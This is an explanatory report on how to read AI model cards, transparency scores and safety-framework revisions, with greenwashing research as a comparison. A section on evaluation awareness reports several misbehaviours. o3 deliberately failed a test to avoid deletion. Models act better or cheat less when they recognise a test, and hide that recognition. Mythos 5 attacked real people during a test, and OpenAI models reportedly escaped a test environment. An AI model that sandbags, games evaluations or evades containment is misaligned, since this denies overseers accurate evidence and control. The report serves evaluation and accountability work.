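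STREAM's 28 criteria cover only a model card's reporting, so a card could satisfy all of them and still describe a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card can comply even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade means that an expert reader has enough information to find any flaws.

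### Three model cards from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three model cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These companies were among the most open at the time; some others had published no card for their main model, or too little to grade. Two authors graded most of the tests separately, though only one made the initial assessment for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

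Even the better-reported tests met only about half the criteria that applied to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies left out different information, so a developer that matched the best of the three on each criterion would have met 16 of 23 at least in part, including 8 in full.

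None of the cards met the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three omissions: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Without these, a reader can't tell how hard the test was, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the result mattered. Developers may have had good reasons to leave some of this out, since a detailed question about a pathogen could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers black out the sensitive parts or show the full details to an independent body that can publicly vouch for them.

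One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. The model card doesn't make clear whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning. The test was also too short to measure performance precisely. A model that got 23 of the 33 right would score 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from the low 50s to the mid-80s, and that range accounts only for luck in the choice of questions.

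Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it scored somewhat better than they did. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on one test, because they took a harder version, but the expanded chart still gives a reader much more reason for concern than the original did.

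The study covers only three cards, all from before STREAM existed, and its authors had helped write the standard. They accept that other graders could reasonably disagree with some of their marks, but the finding that example questions and human scores were missing depends little on judgement.

### How a test format hid an improvement

The o3 card included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and used it to test o3 and its predecessor, o1.

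| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

A reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology. In the harder format, where a model has to judge every option and one mistake loses the mark, o3 scored nine percentage points higher, a relative gain of about a quarter. The likely reason is that the card's version was saturated, meaning too easy to separate good models from better ones. The harder format gives less credit for partial knowledge, which makes an improvement easier to see. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

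The lower scores are also more worrying, because SecureBio reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% in the harder format, where o3 scored 44%, about twice as high. Someone who saw only "59%" and "44%" might easily have guessed that the 44% came from a weaker model.

OpenAI stated the test's format in its card, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it had done so for another test that it changed from multiple choice to free text. A reader who sees no improvement from one model to the next should check whether the earlier model's score was already too close to the maximum for the test to show any.

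### Model cards in 2026

Reed and colleagues thought that model cards were becoming more detailed, and Anthropic's 2026 cards support this in several respects. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes from its biology tests, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 identifies agent tests that Anthropic ran without the safeguards it adds for customers, and a test of covert influence campaigns that used a variant with reduced safety training.

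Developers have also published unfavourable findings about their own models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". ifeng reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. Such admissions are stronger evidence than reassurances, because a developer has little reason to invent them.

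Model cards are still sometimes unclear about what results would change their conclusions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of Anthropic's November card, cites an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biology projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the higher biology threshold, but complains that readers can't tell what number would have crossed it.

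Anthropic is more specific about AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, it bases a reassuring conclusion partly on the claim that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development work. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that estimate in disputing Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Outsiders could argue about this only because Anthropic had published a number.

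The November card also includes a summary of METR's outside testing. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is still better evidence than a developer's unsupported account, but it is not fully independent of Anthropic. These examples come mostly from one company, so they are weak evidence about reporting across the industry.

### Harms that nobody tested for

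On 25 April 2025, OpenAI made a mistake that better reporting would not have prevented. It released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account it published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had done well in its standard pre-release tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the results were favourable. It later concluded that this had been the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,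 since people often reward a model for agreeing with them. The same bias could have affected the user trial.

If OpenAI had published a card for that update with full details of every test it ran, the card could have reported every figure correctly and received full marks from a STREAM grader without mentioning the problem that forced the withdrawal. STREAM helps readers judge the tests in a card, but it has no criterion for tests the developer never thought of running.

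Readers can partly protect themselves by listing the harms that matter to them before they open the card. A company that wants to build CV-sorting software on a general-purpose model would list "ranks older applicants lower", then probably find pages on biological weapons and nothing about age and job applications. It should treat that harm as unmeasured, however good the other results are. This method works only for harms readers can think of, so they also need reports from people who have used the product.

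### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen and fully reported test may be a poor guide to real use, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes its effects on two kinds of test. In a test of ability, a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, once gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, and o3 worked out the correct answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail. In a test of behaviour, a model might act better than it otherwise would, and the card would then report better conduct than customers will get.

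By late 2026, AI models very commonly recognized that they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng's summary.

Anthropic's own figure is lower but measures something more serious. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the conversations reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1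 and 32% for Opus 5. The two figures are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on it. cheema also points out that the card gives little indication of whether the affected choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

An informal experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task. If the result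 holds, a developer whose test was that obvious would report about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without the warning.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. What a model believes the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also revealed that the test was about behaviour.

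Training can make the problem worse. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that one set of Anthropic's test scenarios closely resembled material used to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. Late in training, the share of those scenarios in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. The overview also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 feigned good behaviour on reworded versions of a published test but not on the original wording. A developer that reported only the original test would have given readers the wrong impression.

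Readers can't conclude that a model seldom recognizes tests because its model card shows that it seldom mentions being tested. O'Brien cites AISI results in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Good and bad results therefore deserve different treatment. In the invented market described earlier, 30% of defective products passed an independent test, and a product that passed had a 7% chance of being defective. If half of the defective products that used to fail could now recognise the test and behave well, 65% would pass, and the chance of a defect after a pass would double to about 15%. Bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence. During a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the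 test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

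If a model card reports only a low rate of misconduct on a test, that could mean that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test. The most useful thing a developer can add is a second rate, either from the same task with the signs of a test removed or from real use. If the two rates are close, a reader can give the reported good behaviour more weight.

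## Finding what a statement omits, changes or leaves ambiguous

A compliance statement can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true, so checking each sentence for accuracy is not enough. A developer may report one misconduct rate but omit a second that would help readers interpret it. Readers may not know whether nobody measured the second rate or the developer measured it and disliked the result. A developer may also weaken a promise after readers last checked it, or make a promise with two possible meanings.

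### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box of apples to explain why silence should count against a seller. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to give the true number.

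Economists use the term "unravelling" for what happens when the best sellers disclose their results and the others then have to follow. Suppose five vendors of CV-sorting software have each measured how much more often their product wrongly rejects older applicants than younger ones. The gaps are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 6 points, so the vendors with gaps of 2 and 4 gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 8 from the remaining three, so the vendor with a gap of 6 publishes too. That leaves an average of 9, so the vendor with a gap of 8 publishes. Buyers can then infer that the one vendor that hasn't published has the largest gap.

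Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when something is missing. The buyer then adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is full disclosure. In such a market, a law against lying would be enough to make companies disclose what they know, without a law such as SB 53 that requires them to publish it.

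The market for AI does not meet these conditions. No reader of a model card has a complete list of the tests the developer ran, whereas buyers can see the size of a box. Many claims are also too vague to check, like the claim of the doctor in Grossman's example to be the best in the world at treating ulcers.

A vendor may also be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose five more vendors sell software with the same five gaps but haven't tested it. The tested vendors with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 still gain by publishing. That leaves a silent group of the five untested vendors and the two worst tested ones, with an average gap of about 6.9 points. The tested vendors with gaps of 8 and 10 look better if they stay silent than if they publish, so the unravelling stops. Buyers who assume the worst of every silent vendor will misjudge most of them, while buyers who assume the average will underestimate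 the gaps of the two vendors that know they have a problem.

Readers may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to pass it on, and a receiver then chose how to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender stayed silent. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted this correctly.

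Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of AI software rarely get any, because a vendor that left out an error rate is unlikely to reveal it after the sale. Professional buyers might be more suspicious than experimental participants, but their task is also harder because a model card can omit hundreds of details.

### What AI developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, records some of these omissions. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they have disclosed particular kinds of information about the resources used to build their main model, the model itself, or its use after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney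 each scored 14.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, according to the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A model that saw the questions during training may be remembering the answers, so readers can't tell from the test scores in any company's model card how well the model would do on new questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, also earned no points on the index for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

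The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024, but companies changed less than that fall suggests. The researchers replaced many indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies did become less open. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's summary for Stanford HAI, reports that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

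The scores also partly measure how much effort companies put into answering. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and may have missed information the companies could have pointed out.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the most recent. *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 study of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, still used its criteria. But the models scored in the December edition are now old. They include OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), so a buyer shouldn't apply the scores to a company's current products.

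*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found similar gaps for less prominent models in a review of 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, many of them superficially. The cards also used many different headings, including 97 for usage information alone, so a reader who searches for one heading may wrongly conclude that information is missing when it appears under another.

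*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer has little control over how people use it. All but two had a model card, and about 75% had safety-specific content, but only 21% referred to a policy on acceptable uses. The 75% is a generous figure because the study searched for keywords. A card could count if it warned that the model "may generate harmful content" but didn't describe any test.

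A model's download count predicted almost nothing about how much its card contained, but the identity of the developer made a clear difference. This is evidence against unravelling in practice, because the most popular models should have had fuller cards if users penalised developers for leaving information out. But people who download a free model may care less about its documentation than a hospital that pays for its model.

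Companies sometimes publish information too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card weeks later. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A customer choosing a model in those weeks could not know whether the card was late or would never appear.

### Why a transparency score is not a safety score

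The index awards points for disclosing a fact, even if the fact is unfavorable. A vendor that publishes a gap of 10 percentage points between older and younger applicants would score higher than one that measured a gap of 2 and didn't publish it, though the first vendor's product is worse. Many of the indicators, such as those on energy use or data labelers' pay, also have little to do with whether a product is safe to use. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders have a great deal of information about how it builds and distributes its models, which they still have to examine.

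Rankings also depend heavily on the questions. An automated system built by Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI's documentation about 80%, while the index gave xAI 14. The system assigned 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, used AI models to search for and grade public documents, and covered different xAI models than the index did. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average was 64%. Two small Llama models from Meta were among the ten best, though Meta scored only 31 in the index. A vendor that advertises a high transparency score may have picked the most flattering one.

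A low score is still useful to a buyer because it shows how much they would have to take on trust. The buyer then has to find out whether the missing items matter for the intended use, since an overall score does not show this.

### Good reasons for withholding information

Some omissions protect the public, such as leaving out test questions on pathogens or the exact rules of a model's safety filter. Others protect the business. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation can expose a company's training methods and data sources to competitors, and takes staff time that a company in a hurry would rather spend on the product. Wan and colleagues leave open how burdensome transparency is and when it conflicts with other values.

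If a reason for secrecy applies equally to good and bad products, vendors of both will stay silent about equally often, so their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Readers should therefore check whether the reason covers the particular item that is missing. The risk of helping an attacker explains why a card omits questions about pathogens, but not why it omits the number of questions. Trade secrecy may explain why a vendor won't describe its training data, but it is a poor explanation for withholding an error rate for older applicants, because a competitor could learn very little from that rate about how the software works.

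An omission is more suspicious when competitors publish the same item or when the company itself used to. IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company in the index satisfied, so at least one developer was able to do it. This is only weak evidence against the others, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and may lose less by being open. It is more suspicious when a company stops reporting a figure, because the company has shown that it can collect the figure and was once willing to release it.

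A company may tell a regulator things it doesn't say publicly. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the 13 developers it covers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Private disclosure can lead a regulator to act, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't see it. A buyer can at least ask which authority received the information and when.

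### Commitments that change without notice

Readers who rely on a promise in a safety framework also need to know whether the current version still contains it. Developers revise these frameworks, and most people learn about a revision from the company's own account, such as a blog post or a list of changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

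For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. These examples come from the study:

| Classification | Change to the framework | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | The list of changes states it |
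| Partially announced | Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six | The list mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction |
| Silent | OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with an optional clause on third-party evaluation | None of the twelve listed changes mentions it |

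The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate counts partial announcements as silence and is (134 + 118) ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the changes that were not mentioned and is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The strict rate is more useful to someone who reads only the company's summary, and the lenient rate to someone who checks every vague line against the full text.

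These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the rates to about 71% and 43%.

Companies usually gave some hint that they had changed a commitment, but they were vaguer about weakening one than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakened commitments (including those removed or moved to another document) went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%.

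Of the two explanations Zhu considers, decoupling fits the pattern better. Decoupling is a gap between the policies an organisation displays and what it does. The other explanation is that the staff who write these summaries may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, but this alone would not make them vaguer about weakenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide anything, since the writers may just be keener to describe the new measures they championed.

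The study also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. With those included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Under Zhu's rules, a change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counted as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

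The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Claude classified them first, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Other runs and versions of Claude served as the independent check, although 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Two of these checkers agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced it was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they drew the line between "announced" and "partially announced" differently. Re-examining the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the exact lenient figure deserves less trust.

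The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If announcing any change in a section counts as announcing every change in it, the strict rate falls to 49%. Without similar measurements for other industries, nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

Readers can avoid most of these problems by saving a copy of the framework and using a word processor to compare it with the next version. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions. For the revision that Zhu traced, the comparison showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a comparison for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. Dates and version numbers are not enough to detect a revision, because companies in the study replaced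 nine files without changing the label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, and the EU code requires signatories to explain how and why they changed theirs. A company can satisfy both with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Without such a list, a company can truthfully say each year that it complies with its safety framework while the framework requires less and less.

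### A safeguard with two readings

Revisions can also make a commitment harder to check. Google DeepMind's framework once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". An outsider could compare the older threshold with an estimate such as METR's, which put the speed-up at Anthropic at about 1.9x, but to use the newer one they would first have to establish how large a speed-up counts as substantial.

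A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, shows what happens when a company has to apply an unclear commitment. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models' dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that under the framework OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" in a risk area until safeguards are in place, and that chief executive Sam Altman had called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

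The argument was about which safeguards those were. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as requiring special protections against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. Examples of misalignment include deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these protections. If so, the company may have broken SB 53 as well as its own promise.

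OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified that the extra protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and internal experts agreed.

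The two sides therefore disagree about both the rule and the facts. If high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger the protections, OpenAI was obliged to apply them regardless of the model's autonomy. If the rule also requires long-range autonomy, OpenAI was obliged to apply them only if the model had it. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argues that these tests can't establish whether the model had it, particularly since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

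OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its rule. It assumed the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold because it could not be sure, but for autonomy it concluded that the extra protections were unnecessary because its tests had not shown the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the protections even on its own reading of the rule. This difference weakens the argument that the model clearly fell outside the rule, but it doesn't prove a violation, since the framework may permit different standards of proof.

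Whether the wording was ambiguous is also disputed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that they did not look ambiguous to him. Even if they were ambiguous, the timing counts against OpenAI, which published its clarification with the model, when it had an interest in the narrower reading. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before release. A reader can check any framework for similar problems by rewriting each commitment as an if-then statement and asking who decides whether the condition has been met and how they measure it. If the company decides and there is no agreed method, the commitment gives a buyer little to rely on.

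The dispute remains publicly unresolved. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, experts again questioned whether the company had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

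In September, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the February dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, while people outside OpenAI would have to agree on a test for autonomy before they could check for it.

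## What research on greenwashing shows about self-published claims

Greenwashing means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Researchers who study it have an advantage over people reading a model card, because for some kinds of pollution they can compare what companies said with a record of what they did. Since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Researchers can compare the releases of companies that made a public promise about pollution with those of similar companies that made none, and estimate how strong the promise was as evidence of what a company did.

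The factories file these reports themselves, so the figures aren't fully independent. But the law specifies which chemicals they must count, so a company can't improve its record by choosing a more favorable measure, as it can in a sustainability brochure. The same requirement applies to factories that have made no promises.

Decoupling requires a company to do less than it has announced, but selective disclosure can happen even when the company does everything it says. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, define selective disclosure as revealing mostly favourable or fairly harmless indicators to obscure less impressive overall performance. They treat greenwashing as one type of selective disclosure, though other writers also use the word for plain falsehoods.

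### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, as public opinion of the whole industry fell, the main US chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it decide by how much. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check this assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

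King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used EPA data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms to test whether members polluted less. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a factory of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. This kept large plants from being rated as dirty simply because they produced more.

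Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, which is consistent with adverse selection. They were also larger and better known, so some probably joined to protect their reputation. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The stricter model's estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. We can therefore be fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress relative to other firms, but much less confident that it slowed them down.

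A member could still have truthfully advertised a large improvement, because toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade. But after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old rate. Someone who looked only at the members' figures would have credited Responsible Care with a fall that happened across the industry. A developer's claim that its latest model misbehaves less than the previous one needs the same comparison with other developers' models.

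The study has weaknesses. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. The programme may also have helped non-members improve, for instance by drawing campaigners' attention to them.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the safety body that US nuclear operators set up, which seems to have worked much better. A government regulator backed it, and after receiving one of the body's assessments, the regulator inspected the plant and shut it down. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business'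 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform.

### Measuring selective disclosure

King and Lenox studied a promise. Marquis and Toffel studied the figures companies publish, and had to find a way of measuring what was missing from them. For each company they calculated two shares:

*selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of environmental damage those indicators cover*

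The paper's example is a railway that produces 27 kinds of pollution. It publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A reader who counted the published figures would think the railway much more open than it is. A company that published figures for only its worst pollutants would get a negative score.

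In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 and found that the most environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively than cleaner ones. They attribute this to scrutiny from regulators and campaigners, who watch heavy polluters closely and are likely to catch one that leaves out its worst figure. The pattern was stronger in countries with many environmental groups and in those with strong civil liberties, where people can complain about a company in public. It was also stronger among companies listed on foreign stock exchanges, which usually demand more openness.

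These are correlations, and the measure has two weaknesses. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, although excluding companies that publish nothing barely changed the results. Also, Trucost, a research firm, estimated the damage figures from each company's revenue in each of its industries, so an unusually clean steelmaker could look as dirty as a typical one of the same size.

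If the finding carries over to AI, buyers have more reason to worry about omissions by vendors that get little outside scrutiny. Evaluators, journalists and groups like The Midas Project read leading developers' model cards closely, but a company that sells CV-sorting software to forty customers can leave out its worst figure and reasonably expect no one to ask about it.

### Whether cleaner companies publish more

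In the theory of unravelling, buyers treat silence as a bad sign, so disclosure starts with the companies that have the best results and spreads down towards the worst. If disclosure stops partway, the companies that publish should be cleaner than those that don't. Accounting researchers have tested this against toxic-release data and come to opposite conclusions. Dennis Patten (2002) examined the 1990 annual reports of 131 US companies and found that those that released more toxic chemicals for their size wrote more about the environment. Peter Clarkson and three colleagues (2008) studied 191 US companies in five highly polluting industries and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more.

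The two studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Patten looked at annual reports, where a company under pressure can easily add a few reassuring paragraphs. Clarkson's team looked at separate environmental reports and company websites, and their scoring gave the most weight to hard figures such as emissions. A dirty company can't match a clean one's emissions figures without lying. So companies with poor records may write more text, and companies with good records may publish more figures.

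That explanation doesn't account for a 2011 study by Clarkson and two other colleagues, which found that heavier polluters in Australia disclosed more, including more verifiable information. Scrutiny could explain this, since a company already notorious for its pollution loses little by publishing the figures. Whatever the reason, the length of a company's disclosure is a poor guide to its performance. A 200-page system card could likewise come from a developer with good results or from one with many problems to explain.

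### Environmental claims on products

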